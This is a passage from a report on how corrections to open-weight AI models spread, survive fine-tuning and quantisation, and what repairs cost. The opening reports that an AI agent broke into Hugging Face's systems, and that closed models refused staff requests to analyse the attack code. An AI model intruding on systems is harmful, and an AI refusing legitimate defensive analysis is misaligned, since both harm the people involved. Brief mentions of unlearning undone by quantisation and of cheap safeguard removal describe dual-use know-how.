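Hugging Face had a related problem after an AI agent broke into its systems. According to The AI Wire, its staff asked leading closed models to analyse the attack code, but the models' safeguards blocked the request. The staff finished the work on their own computers with a quantised copy of the open model GLM-5.2. The companies behind the closed models may consider such refusals correct, so a user who considers them a fault cannot count on a fix. Hugging Face got the work done by switching models, without repairing any.

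### How fixes to open models travel

The developer of an open model can upload corrected files in place of the old ones or publish them under a new name. Programs that load a model by name usually get the replacement the next time they download it, unless the user has specified a particular revision. Corrections to chat templates and tokenizers can spread this way too. The version number is a poor guide to what changed. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that the weight files differed between minor versions in only 48% of cases.

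Outsiders usually cannot change the developer's repository, so they publish their own. *Qwen3.5-9B-AgentTuned-GGUF*, by willhar, is a version of Alibaba's model meant to use tools and follow instructions better. It combines the original weights with a LoRA adapter trained on 3,200 examples. Other users benefit only if they find this version among the many thousands of Qwen derivatives and trust the person who made it.

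A well-known intermediary can spread a fix much further. Unsloth, which corrected the files for Phi-4 and gpt-oss, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, after Qwen and Google. People who start from its files get its corrections and any mistakes it makes.

If nobody has a fix, the developer can put a warning in the model card, as Alibaba did for the reasoning loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The warning may not reach people who use a derivative of the model. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card, and that cards tended to get shorter and rely more on templates as models passed from one developer to the next.

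Much of the testing is voluntary. In April, oobabooga (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, compared 87 quantised files from seven uploaders with the original model on about 250,000 tokens of text. The measure was KL divergence, which for each token is the sum, over every possible next token, of

*p* log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability the original gives that token and *q* the probability the copy gives it. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the copy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the result is about 0.04. Identical probabilities give 0. This is a good way to find damage from compression, but a copy that reproduces every fault of the original gets a perfect score. A copy in which somebody had repaired a fault would score slightly worse.

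### Advisories and missing tools

Ordinary software has public lists of known flaws. The best known, CVE, numbers each flaw so that a program can warn people who have the affected version. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE is not equipped for faults specific to AI, partly because a model's outputs vary, and proposes a separate database.

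*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes one such database, the AI Vulnerability Database, to which anyone can contribute. It listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and did not cover problems that arise once a model is in use. A list that small cannot do for weights what CVE does for software, and adding an entry does not give anyone a corrected file.

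Better lists might not be enough. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) studied 16,977 models with security weaknesses and found 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 software repositories. These models had also spread through chains of fine-tuned models, even though security advisories were available. Developers often loaded them without checking a file's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. This check would detect tampering, but not a behavioural fault in an authentic file.

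To warn the right people, somebody must first know which models descend from the faulty one. Uploaders can record a model's parent on Hugging Face, but the record relies on them to fill it in accurately. Researchers can also infer ancestry from the weights. Casper and colleagues say that testing whether two models are related takes little computation, but that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Most existing methods also assume that a model has a single parent, so they do not handle merges. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but fine-tuning, merging or quantisation can make it undetectable.

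Somebody would have to test the descendants after finding them, and there is no established way to evaluate thousands of models efficiently. Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports and model cards for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of any method for tracing what happened to a model after release.

### Whether a repair survives

Even people who start from a corrected model may lose the correction when they adapt the model. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models and then fine-tuned the models on commonsense reasoning questions. The table shows the share of 1,000 edits that worked before and after fine-tuning.

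| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Whether an edit survives fine-tuning varies with the model and the editing method, and no simple rule predicts it. Full fine-tuning barely affected MEMIT's edits in GPT-J but removed most of them from Llama 2. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit writes in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edit without raising the loss on the fine-tuning examples. Using these directions keeps an edit from damaging old facts, but it may also make the edit easier to erase.

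*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL retained its original knowledge better than edited facts. Editing reduced the share of original facts the model got right to about 80%, but the share stayed there through four kinds of fine-tuning. Both studies used old models and short facts, so they give little idea of how long a correction to a habit such as flattery would last.

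The best measurements for quantisation come from unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits could restore the knowledge, but rounding to 8 bits did not. Rounding to 8 bits is not always safe, though, since an 8-bit copy of R1 1776 regained its censorship.

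*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026), a preprint dated 1 December, traces part of the problem to the training software. Some unlearning programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If a training step adds 0.001 to a weight of 0.5, the result rounds back to 0.5, so ten such steps leave the weight at 0.5 instead of raising it to 0.51. In the programs tested, this froze 83–95% of the weights being trained.

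The changes that survived were mostly in weights near zero, where bfloat16 values are closer together. Some 4-bit formats have a wide gap between values near zero, which erases these changes. Small changes spread over many weights normally survive rounding better. If rounded values are 0.01 apart and training raises every weight by 0.002, about one weight in five crosses a boundary and moves by the full 0.01, which preserves the average change. If the preprint's explanation is right, repairers could avoid much of the problem by keeping a more precise copy of the weights during training. They would still need to test the compressed files that people run.

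### Who can afford a repair

Retraining a model costs far more than making a small change to it. The memory figures below are for an 8-billion-weight model. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the program stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. The last two rows use Ai2's figures for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, at $2 per chip-hour.

| Repair | What it takes | Who can usually do it |
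|---|---|---|
| Correct a setting or template | A text editor | Any user who knows what to change |
| Train an adapter on weights rounded to 4 bits | About 4 GB for the weights, plus working memory | Someone with one good graphics card |
| Fine-tune every weight | About 128 GB | A company or university with several data-centre chips |
| Repeat all post-training | 9 days on 1,024 chips, about $440,000 | A well-funded laboratory that has the data |
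| Retrain from the start | 56 days on 1,024 chips, $2.75 million | The developer or a similar organisation |

Computing time often costs less than the other work in fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Their estimate is for attempts to remove a model's safeguards, but a repair can use the same procedure. Preparing good examples and testing carefully may cost more, as the expert work behind R1 1776 suggests.

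The models that people download most are the cheapest to repair. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. The largest open model released in the first eight months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so loading it requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few of its users could afford to train an adapter for it, let alone prepare the examples and test the result.
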